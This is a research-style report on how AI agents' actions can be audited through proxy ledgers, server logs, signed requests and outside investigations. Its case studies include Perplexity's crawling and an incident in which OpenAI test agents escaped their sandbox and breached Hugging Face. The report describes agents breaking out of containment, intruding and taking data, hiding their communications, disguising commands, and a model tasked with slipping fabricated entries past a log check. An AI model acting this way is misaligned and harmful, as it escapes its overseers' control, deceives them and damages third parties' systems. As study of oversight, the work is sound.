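The single false alarm in the DeepSeek sessions makes the checks look better than they were, because it depends on exemptions the researchers added later. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the fabrication check flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs, mostly over one harmless condition at the end of a session. The GPT-5.5 sessions are the better test because the researchers could no longer adjust anything. The check also flagged all 199 clean logs that the researchers compared with the ledger from a different task, so the rules were not simply too loose to flag anything. The 52 of 56 in the last row reflects a later correction to the scoring script, which could not read opencode's exported database properly and would originally have counted only 47.

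The zeros also exclude the omission check, which flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs. The check was right, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls in those logs, but nobody had tampered with them. It later flagged six cline logs in which the harness had shortened long files. An auditor who finds a missing entry still has to work out whether the cause is a bug, an abbreviation or an attempt to hide something.

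The fabrication check raised no false alarms in 140 logs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. At that rate, if one log in twenty contained a false entry, roughly a third of the check's flags could be wrong. Mohammadi does a similar calculation for a judge with no false alarms in 100 clean sessions. The problem is milder for the fabrication check because it points to a particular passage, which an auditor can examine.

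The checks do not cover the whole log. The last tool output of a session never goes back to the model, so the proxy has no copy of it, and the sandbox recorded only the exit code of the program that produced it. One of the two misses in the main GPT-5.5 test was a change to such an output. The fabrication check also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes. When the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip false entries past the check, all 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that exploited a flaw in how the check handled repeated text succeeded. A one-line fix then stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also caused false alarms on 2 of 21 clean cline logs.

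The researchers also built a harness that replaced a failed test result with a pass before either the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the false pass. The exit codes revealed the replacement in all 11 sessions where there was a failure to replace, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary sessions. In two of the sessions with this harness, the agent never fixed the fault. The Claude reader got both right from the log alone but got both wrong when it also had the ledger. Two sessions are very few, but the ledger did not help models name the fault elsewhere either. Its benefit came from the mechanical comparison, and the researchers did not test whether a model could find alterations using the ledger.

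### Who would keep the ledger

In the experiment, the researchers treated the harness as untrusted and assumed that they, as operators of the sandbox, were honest. When an outside company complains about an agent, the suspect is more often the operator or developer, who controls the harness, the machine and any ledger on it. That ledger is therefore part of the developer's log. Dai and colleagues accept this, and describe a ledger with no outside copy as a consistency check under the operator's control. *HANSARD* similarly requires records to be captured outside the agents' influence, which protects against tampering by an agent but not necessarily by its operator.

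The arrangement fits best where a company runs another firm's agent on its own computers and wants to check that firm's software. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a tool that could do this without any change to the agent. It attaches small monitoring programs to the operating system and the encryption library, so it can read the agent's traffic with the model and log the processes, files and connections that follow. It slowed three tasks in Claude Code by 0.4% to 4.9%. In one test it recorded an entire attack in which hidden instructions led an agent to send out a file of account details. Zheng and colleagues did not compare their trace with the harness's own log, so the error rates from *Hearsay* cannot be applied to this tool.

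The model provider is another candidate. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An outsider would also need the provider's cooperation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), two of the four vendors it examined sign tool calls so that the provider can authenticate them, but third parties can't use the signatures to verify where a call came from. When a developer runs its own agent, it is also the model provider, so the provider's copies would not be an independent record.

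Special hardware might let an operator keep the ledger and still convince others to trust it. *AI Identity* (2026) describes processors with an isolated area that can prove to a remote verifier which code is running inside it. An operator could run the ledger program there and prove that it was unmodified. The proof would not show that all the agent's traffic had passed through the program, which is the coverage problem from the email case.

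Whoever keeps the ledger must also avoid losing entries. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a ledger silently lost 9.66% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. A lost entry would make a genuine passage in the harness's log look fabricated. If the log lacked the same entry, neither check would detect the omission.

### Actions on other people's systems

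None of the 84 sessions in the main GPT-5.5 test involved an outside system. The researchers had closed the network except for the connection to the model, and no other connection succeeded. This prevented the harness from bypassing the ledger. An agent that files permit applications has to reach the council's website, so its operator cannot close the network in the same way.

For the permit form, the proxy would record the tool call, including each field's value, and any reply the harness passed back to the model. The sandbox would record that a browser had started. Neither would have a copy of the application in the council's database. If the harness sent the form itself, without starting another program or changing a file, the sandbox might have no entry. The ledger would need another recording point on outgoing traffic that could read encrypted requests.

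Exit codes would also be less useful. They exposed the false test results because a failing test returns a different code from a passing one. A command-line program such as curl, which sends web requests, normally returns the success code even when the site answers with an error page. The sandbox's list of processes might still catch an agent that misreports its own commands, which does happen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found disguised commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from a real incident (METR, 2026).

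The council's own records could take the ledger's place in the comparison. If the council's access log showed a request with no matching tool call, the harness may have omitted the call, and if a submission in the agent's log never reached the council, the entry may have been fabricated or the delivery may have failed. But Dai and colleagues matched exact text, and an access log normally lacks what the agent typed, so an auditor would often have to match on time, address and page, or ask the council for its database entries. *Hearsay* gives no error rates for this kind of matching, and they would probably be worse than those in the sandbox, where the ledger held every message in full. A signed receipt from the council for each request would make the matching easier.

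## What a website can record: Cloudflare's test of Perplexity, and signed requests

In *Hearsay*, everything the agent acted on was inside the researchers' sandbox. An agent on the open web acts on someone else's server, and the server's owner is the obvious candidate to keep a second record of what the agent does. That record can include only what reaches the server.

| What the server can record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
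|---|---|---|
| Time | When the request arrived | When the user asked for it |
| Network address | The last machine on the route | Who was using that machine |
| User-Agent and other headers | How the client describes itself | Whether the description is true |
| Details of how the client opened the connection | Roughly what kind of software it is | Which company ran the software |
| Page, method and submitted text | What the client asked for | Why |
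| Reply | What the site sent back | What the agent did with it |
| Change to the database | The effect on the site | Whether the user wanted it |

None of this identifies the model, its instructions, its purpose or the person behind it. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes how this works in an *agentic browser*, a web browser with an agent built in. The harness and the model communicate without going through the website, which receives only the requests the browser then makes. Two models with different instructions could cause identical requests.

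The User-Agent is weak evidence even of deception. Chrome's User-Agent includes the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari because many websites change their pages according to the browser name, and browser makers try to avoid getting a worse version. A client that calls itself Chrome may be hiding something, or its maker may just want pages to display properly. Network addresses can also be weak evidence. Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that cloud platforms own the addresses their customers use, so little ties such an address to the company renting it.

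### Cloudflare's test

Cloudflare is a delivery company like one that might sit in front of the council's website. Roughly a fifth of websites use its systems, according to Information Age's *Perplexity accused of stealth crawling websites*, so it has records of traffic to many sites. Perplexity runs an answer engine, which looks up web pages and has a model write a reply from them.

Some of Cloudflare's customers complained that Perplexity was still reading pages they had closed to it. They had barred it in *robots.txt*, a file in which a site owner lists what automated visitors may read. That file is only a request, so they had also set firewall rules to block Perplexity's two declared crawlers, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a post on Cloudflare's blog from August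 2025, describe the test that followed:

1. Cloudflare bought several new domains and put content on them. No search engine had indexed the sites, and Cloudflare had not publicised them.
2. It barred all automated visitors in robots.txt and blocked both declared crawlers at the firewall.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the sites.
4. It compared the answers with the sites' content and examined the requests that had arrived.

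Perplexity answered with details of what was on the pages. Cloudflare recorded requests from Perplexity's declared crawler and, after blocking it, from a client with the User-Agent of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. This client used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. When Cloudflare blocked the second client too, Perplexity still answered, but from other sources and without those details.

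Cloudflare then looked for the same client across its whole network, using what Corral and colleagues call "a combination of machine learning and network signals". They report 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one, whose activity covered tens of thousands of domains. If those figures are right, the undeclared crawler made between 11% and 23% of their combined requests. They inferred that Perplexity conceals its crawler's identity to get around site owners' wishes. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler for its customers.

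Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for other people's traffic. In the statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, which rents out cloud browsers. It said it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also said that its visits answer users' questions and that it neither stores the content nor trains on it. Cloudflare told Information Age that Perplexity was trying to deflect attention from its own actions.

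### Which parts of the claim hold up

The test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained content from sites that had barred it, by some route other than its declared crawlers. The content was new, Cloudflare had published it nowhere else, and the declared crawlers were blocked, yet Perplexity's answers still contained it. Blocking the second client then removed the details from the answers, as one would expect if that client had been supplying them. The answers are Perplexity's own output, so this part of the evidence doesn't rest entirely on Cloudflare's logs. Anyone with a spare domain could have repeated the test at the time. A failure to repeat the result now would prove little, because the behaviour would almost certainly change once Cloudflare's post appeared, as Corral and colleagues predicted.

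Perplexity doesn't really contest this part in the reply TechRadar quotes. It accepts that it sometimes uses BrowserBase, so the requests to the test sites may have come from there on its behalf. In that case, BrowserBase would own the machines and Perplexity would have ordered the visit. A site can't tell from its log whether that happened or Perplexity's own machines visited under another name.

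The volume estimate is much less certain. On a site with no other visitors, Cloudflare could attribute a request to Perplexity because it had just asked Perplexity a question. On a customer's site it had only the fingerprint, and Corral and colleagues don't report which features they matched or an error rate. Even a fingerprint that wrongly matched only one request in a thousand would produce 3 million false matches from 3 billion ordinary requests. They do report that Cloudflare's system scored all the undeclared activity as automated, but requests from BrowserBase's other customers would presumably be automated too, so the scores don't refute Perplexity's objection.

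The two companies' figures differ by a factor of at least 67, and neither published records that would let an outsider choose between them. BrowserBase's records probably could have settled the disagreement, since a company that rents out browsers needs to know which customer used them. But BrowserBase had an interest in the outcome, because Perplexity was its customer. Cloudflare had an interest too, since it sells tools for blocking bots and had launched a campaign about a month earlier to give publishers more control over AI crawlers.

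Motive is even harder to establish from a server. Every test site barred crawlers, so the test could not show whether the Chrome-like client would have visited an open site anyway. In Cloudflare's comparison with ChatGPT, OpenAI's client read robots.txt and stopped. When Cloudflare removed the ban from the file but returned a block page, the client stopped again, and no other client followed it. This shows that an answer engine can respect both robots.txt and a block page, and that the test sites didn't attract stray visitors. Finding out how Perplexity had configured its software, and why, would require Perplexity's own records.

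The test also can't show whether Perplexity was "crawling", in the sense of collecting pages in bulk. Every visit to the test sites followed a question from Cloudflare, which fits Perplexity's description of its visits as user-driven. But a user's wish to read a page is separate from the owner's permission, and the owners of these sites had refused Perplexity-User by name.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

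Cloudflare could build sites that nobody else visited, but Amazon had to pick out an agent among its real customers. Perplexity launched Comet, an agentic browser, in July 2025. Comet's agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's own account. To do this, it has to share the user's cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in. Educated Guesswork describes an agent that shares all such data as "basically the user" from the site's side.

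An earlier Perplexity product was easier to trace than Comet. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a lawyer's letter to Perplexity on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) writes that in November 2024 Perplexity placed orders for its users through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Amazon could tie those orders to Perplexity by the account. Comet instead used the customers' accounts and Chrome's User-Agent. Kaba writes that Amazon still identified Comet's activity by early August 2025 and blocked it, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block. Kaba does not specify which records Amazon used to identify Comet. Amazon had an obvious reason to keep that private, but outsiders can't check the identification without it.

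That mattered less than it might have, because the main facts were hardly in dispute. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to adopt a User-Agent that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a federal district court issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order pending trial) barring Comet's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site.

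The district court found that Comet entered accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026) reports that the order cited Amazon's evidence of the many hours its staff had spent building tools to detect and block Comet. Amazon needed that evidence to show a loss of at least $5,000, which the federal law requires. The evidence records what Amazon's employees did, and only indirectly what the agent did.

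The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the injunction before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court vacated it on 4 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the decision depended on which computers communicate with each other. The Assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the Assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law.

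Neither Wilson Sonsini nor Ropes & Gray mentions a server log in explaining that result, and it is hard to see how one could have settled the point. The screenshots and instructions pass between the customer and Perplexity, so Amazon has no record of them. Someone who installed Comet on their own computer and monitored its connections could have checked the description independently.

The ruling separates the question of which software generated a request from the question of who legally made it, which a log tends to combine. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law teacher Eric Goldman observes that courts are still unsure who takes the legally significant actions online. The answer may also affect how companies build agents. Wilson Sonsini advise developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the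 sites their agents visit. This is sensible legal advice, but if developers follow it, their network addresses will appear in fewer site logs, and sites will more often have only the customer's address for tracing a request.

The case isn't over, because the appeals court sent it back to the district court. The appeals court limited its holding to "access" under the two hacking laws and left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. Amazon said in a statement that it disagreed with the decision and was considering its next steps, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

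### How an agent signs a request

Sites could identify agents more reliably if the agents signed their requests. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, sets out a way to do this. Meunier and Major, who work at Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current version. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), an existing standard for signing web traffic. For the agent that files the shopkeeper's permit application, it would work like this:

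1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one at a web address, by default a standard location on its own domain.
2. Before each request, the agent's software writes out the fields it will sign, with their values. These must include the council's host name or the full address of the page, and the web address that leads to the operator's keys. The software adds the time of signing, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the key. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours.
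3. The software signs this text with the private key and sends the request with three extra headers. They carry the signature, the list of signed fields and the address for the keys.
4. The council's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it actually received and checks the signature against it.

Let *m* be the text containing the signed fields and their values. The agent computes *s* = Sign(*k*<sub>private</sub>, *m*), and the council checks whether Verify(*k*<sub>public</sub>, *m*, *s*) succeeds. If anyone changes a signed value in transit, the council rebuilds a different *m* and the check fails.

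The check has three possible outcomes: verified, invalid, and unverified, which applies when the server can't get the key. Meunier and Major want sites to distinguish unverified from invalid because the operator's key server may be down. Zhao separates "undecidable" from "contradicted" for much the same reason.

A valid signature shows that someone who holds a key published at that address signed those fields, but not that the operator is honest or that the council allows the request.

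### What the site gains by keeping the signature

The council could add a false entry to its access log for a visit by any company's agent, but it couldn't produce a valid signature for it without the company's private key. This is why Meunier and Major forbid signatures based on a secret that both sides share. With a shared secret, the council could compute the signature itself, so the signature would prove nothing to anyone else.

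The protection extends only to the fields the agent signed, and the draft's minimum is small.

| Fields the agent signs | What the council could show afterwards |
|---|---|
| Host name only | The key holder signed some request to the council's site for that period |
| Host name, method and page | The key holder signed a submission to the permit form's address |
| Host name, method, page and a hash of the form's contents | The key holder signed a submission with exactly these values |

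If an agent signs only the minimum, anyone who has a copy of the signed request can reuse its signature for any other page on the same site until it expires. A dishonest council could take the signature from a visit to its opening hours page and attach it to an invented permit application. Signing the form's contents would prevent this, but Meunier and Major leave it optional. Most automated requests only fetch pages, and to hash everything an agent uploads, its software would first have to hold the whole upload in memory. This default is unfortunate for investigators, because the requests worth disputing are generally those that change something on a site.

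Even a fully signed request could appear in the log twice, with the second entry a copy of the first. A *nonce*, a value the agent uses only once, would expose the copy, but nonces are optional too.

The council would also have to save the signature headers, the values they cover and the public key in use that day, which is more than it normally saves. Operators sometimes replace their keys and remove the old ones, so the key may be gone by the time anyone investigates. If a company such as Cloudflare checks the signature for the site and passes on only the result, the site can show what Cloudflare reported but not the signature itself.

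The council could also make its own pair of keys, sign an invented request and claim that the operator had been publishing that public key at the time. The draft lets operators sign their published list of keys, but with the same keys, so the council could fake that signature too. The key is tied to a domain by the encrypted connection over which the server fetched it, and someone who wasn't party to that connection can't check it later. An outside auditor would therefore want a copy of the operator's keys from a third party, perhaps another website or a web archive.

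Like the seals on an agent's own log, these signatures don't show that the record is complete, because the council can still delete a signed request. They also cover only what the agent sent. Proving what the council's server did with the request would require a receipt signed by the council.

### Stolen keys and agents that do not sign

A thief with the private key can sign as the operator. The draft provides no way to revoke a key, so the operator can only remove it from the published list. Each site goes on accepting the key until the site's saved copy of the list expires, which takes a day under the settings in the draft's example. In a dispute, an operator could also disown an embarrassing request by saying that someone had stolen its key. The natural place to look for a matching session would then be the operator's own log.

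The draft doesn't identify the person who gave the agent its task, and Meunier and Major advise against keys that belong to individuals, because sites could use them to track people. The draft also leaves delegation for later work, but it allows two parties to sign one request. In their example, a user's agent signs the request, and the remote browser it works through adds its own signature over the first. The site can then tell that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it. If BrowserBase and its customers had all signed this way, Cloudflare could have counted Perplexity's requests separately from everyone else's.

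But operators don't have to sign their requests, and one that does can abandon one address for its keys and set up another. Meunier and Major say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. They also warn sites that a missing signature is not evidence that the visitor is a person, a bot or someone trying to evade a rule. Perplexity could have signed the Assistant's requests to Amazon while keeping Chrome's User-Agent, so that pages still displayed properly. But it had refused even to use an identifying User-Agent, so it presumably would have declined to sign.

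IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, adds a card on which operators can state an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. Sites could then read an agent's stated purpose, which ordinary server records don't include. It would still be the operator's own description, like the User-Agent.

In late 2026 the standard is unfinished but in use. ChatGPT's agent was signing its requests by August 2025, according to Corral and colleagues. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, took up the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the revision history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Some deployments still send an older form of one header, and Meunier and Major let sites accept it. They also write that most web requests carry no signature, so for most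 visits a site still has only an address, a User-Agent and whatever it can infer from the connection.

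## The Hugging Face intrusion: the victim's records, OpenAI's and the outside investigators'

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had meant to keep them off the open internet. They reached it anyway, took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and worked from there into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published long accounts drawn from their own records, and three outsiders read some of OpenAI's logs. In the Perplexity case, by contrast, Cloudflare had only its own side of the traffic, and Perplexity disputed what part of it meant.

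OpenAI was testing the agents internally and had not released them to customers. According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was publicly available, but OpenAI ran it in the test with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

### Six weeks of statements

The public account came out in pieces:

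- 16 July: The first was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found an intrusion run by an "autonomous AI agent system", had more than 17,000 recorded events and had reported the matter to law enforcement. It did not know which model was behind the agents.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes its statement that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model".
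- 24 and 25 July: AI executives pressed OpenAI for more detail, as Forlini reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive wanted the details released for the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI answered that its review was still under way.
- 27 July: Hugging Face published a technical timeline of the attack on its website, under the title *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).
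- 29 July: OpenAI (2026) added to its announcement that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its understanding of what the models had done on both companies' networks. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, were assessing the models' behaviour.
- 5 August: OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference, from which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, put together a chronology of events inside the company.
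- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report. The METR and Redwood findings came out the same day, in a report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

In July, OpenAI described the main model as "pre-release", which suggests that a release was coming. In August, it described the model as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. The July description may just have been imprecise, but nobody outside OpenAI has the records to check. Wijk and colleagues attribute the August description to OpenAI, and note that OpenAI redacted some of what they had written about how it trained and used the model.

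Hugging Face's account changed mainly by becoming more definite. On 16 July it was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data. By 27 July it had concluded that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym, and that the only customer records they read were metadata about search queries. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, calls such findings "bounded" because even if the logs a company reviewed show no bulk copying, data may still have left by a route those logs don't cover.

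### How Hugging Face reconstructed the attack

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary at length. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, which works out at just under three actions each. The reconstruction had four main parts:

1. While they were stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside machine that the agents had used as a base.
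2. They decoded most of the encrypted material with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run.
3. They mapped the log entries to the commands the agents had run and to answers the agents had submitted for their evaluation.
4. They matched these actions with Hugging Face's own platform logs, including those from the servers that process datasets.

The recovered logs are unusual evidence because they came from the agents' side of the attack, as a developer's log does, but from a machine that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face owned. OpenAI therefore had no opportunity to edit them before Hugging Face read them. The agents, however, had full control of the program's environment on that machine and could have removed or changed entries before the logs were recovered. The match with the platform logs guards against invented entries, but only for actions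 that reached Hugging Face.

A large part of the timeline consists of actions that mostly did not. The IT firm noze gives the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering and spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
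| 12 July | 3,892 | Using the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, trying to keep access, cleaning up |

These add up to 17,613, the total in the animated replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The first two days account for 28% of the actions, but both reports of 26 August date the first access to Hugging Face's production servers to 11 July. Before then, Hugging Face's own logs could have recorded only what the agents did on its public site. It needed the recovered logs for the rest. It also relied on OpenAI's announcement, which the timeline cites, for how the agents left the test environment.

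The work therefore depended on circumstances another victim might not have. The agents ran much of the campaign from one outside base and left logs there. Hugging Face got those logs before they disappeared and could compare them with platform logs it had kept. If the agents had worked directly from OpenAI's servers, Hugging Face would have been in the same position as the town council with its access log.

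It also had to be able to read the logs it had. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. The rest were in the logs too, but the search found them only after the staff had worked out the key the agents used to encode their traffic.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it looked like an attack. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, so none of the evidence left the company. Hugging Face presents this as a lesson about being prepared. It also helped keep the investigation independent, because the company did not yet know whose agents had attacked it, and any developer whose model it used might have turned out to be responsible.

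The total hardly changed between the first disclosure ("more than 17,000") and the timeline. That suggests Hugging Face had collected most of its evidence before OpenAI came forward, and so without influence from OpenAI's explanation. The explanation did influence how Hugging Face interpreted the evidence, since the timeline describes the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on OpenAI's test.

The total is best read as a minimum, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it was "able to recover". Its first disclosure also mentions "tens of thousands" of automated actions, more than it ever listed, though that may have been a loose phrase. Hugging Face did miss some of the agents' activity. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described a public list of links left by the agents that Hugging Face had not known about, although it said their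 contents duplicated material it already had.

Hugging Face is not neutral about its own defences, either. Its first disclosure credits the discovery to an AI-assisted system that correlated security signals. noze reports that the later timeline is more critical, because it records that several security tools had produced signals but nobody put them together during the attack. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late. A customer who read only the first would have had a better impression of the company's security than the second supports.

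### How the two companies found that they had the same incident

Hugging Face's first disclosure did not name OpenAI, although Hugging Face's systems had already recorded some signs of a link to OpenAI. On 10 July some of the agents had trouble using Hugging Face because it rejected them as bots. Wijk and colleagues report that it did so because the requests came from an OpenAI server. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of another OpenAI server, which supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed that name.

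Hugging Face had good reason to be careful with such clues. An intruder who could break into Hugging Face might have broken into OpenAI first, so a public accusation based on those clues could easily have been wrong.

OpenAI had far better evidence but did not connect it with the attack. On 17 July, a day after the disclosure, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI says that on 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside its research systems, and staff traced this to an ExploitGym run. They also found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been leaving files. On 20 July, according to OpenAI, they discovered Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them.

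Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. It had also come across the same storage account and the OpenAI server's name. One of Willison's favourite details in the chronology is that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked.

The two companies collected their records separately, and the records agreed on three specific details that Hugging Face's disclosure had not mentioned. This is strong evidence of attribution, because the agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence and neither company could have copied the details from the other's public statements. No comparable evidence settled the dispute over Perplexity's crawler.

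The sequence also shows that a developer's log is of little use if nobody looks at it. OpenAI had the records of the agents' sessions throughout. On 27 June, before the intrusion, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal server to exchange messages, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that somebody had gained administrator access to that server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

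The alert that finally led OpenAI to the Hugging Face intrusion concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had left those systems alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise the attack as its own. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI from the server name, but it would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to confirm this.

### Six days inside OpenAI

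Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, in early and mid-August, which brought the total to six days.

OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
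2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did their reasoning develop?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

The first six resemble questions METR had published earlier as a model for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

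OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, and it commented on drafts. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

The outside investigators worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board that agents had improvised on OpenAI's internal package server, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the period. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and original chain of thought during a run. The investigators could ask for more data, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers at some length. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that had done most of the damage. OpenAI told them that its own researchers no longer had access to that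 model either.

#### Testing whether anything was missing

On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They objected in a draft that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, from a simple search for runs that had used the main message board.

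To test the larger collection, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many of the transcripts had gaps, so the collection captured only a little over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100, an estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

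Auditors use this kind of test to check whether records are complete, but here OpenAI held both sets of records. The test would have exposed a careless selection of transcripts, but not an agent whose run and messages were both missing. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had.

The second search also found only agents that had used the message board. It would have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board, though the earlier search for signs of intrusion might have caught that agent. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. Wijk and colleagues believe such channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication, based on references to them in the transcripts.

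The disguised commands that METR found in roughly 7% of transcripts were in this collection. The investigators found only small-scale falsification.

In principle, someone could have run a better test by taking a sample of the 17,613 actions on Hugging Face's list and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. Hugging Face had built the list largely from records that OpenAI had never controlled. A missing action would have revealed a gap in what OpenAI supplied or an error in Hugging Face's reconstruction. However, the investigators relied mainly on two sources, both from OpenAI, and their remit did not cover the extent of the breach. The comparison would also have been laborious, because the transcripts had no times for individual actions and the investigators had to estimate them.

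CrowdStrike may have done something similar, since OpenAI hired it to check the agents' actions on both networks. But OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers, so the firm's role differs from that of an investigator who reports to the public.

#### Reading with the help of a suspect

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), so the three investigators could not have read them all in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand and found mistakes, some only after a long time. They also had to correct their own misunderstandings. Until their third visit, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of a project, but it was the name of an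 agent, usually one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. They never saw it lie to them, but doubt that they would have noticed if it had. Hugging Face had used a model that neither company had built, which avoided this problem, although it presumably still risked ordinary errors.

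If the analysis agents miscounted the messages on the board, another reader with the same data could recount them, but a judgement about why hundreds of agents behaved as they did is much harder to check when it rests on excerpts a model chose.

### Were the terms good enough?

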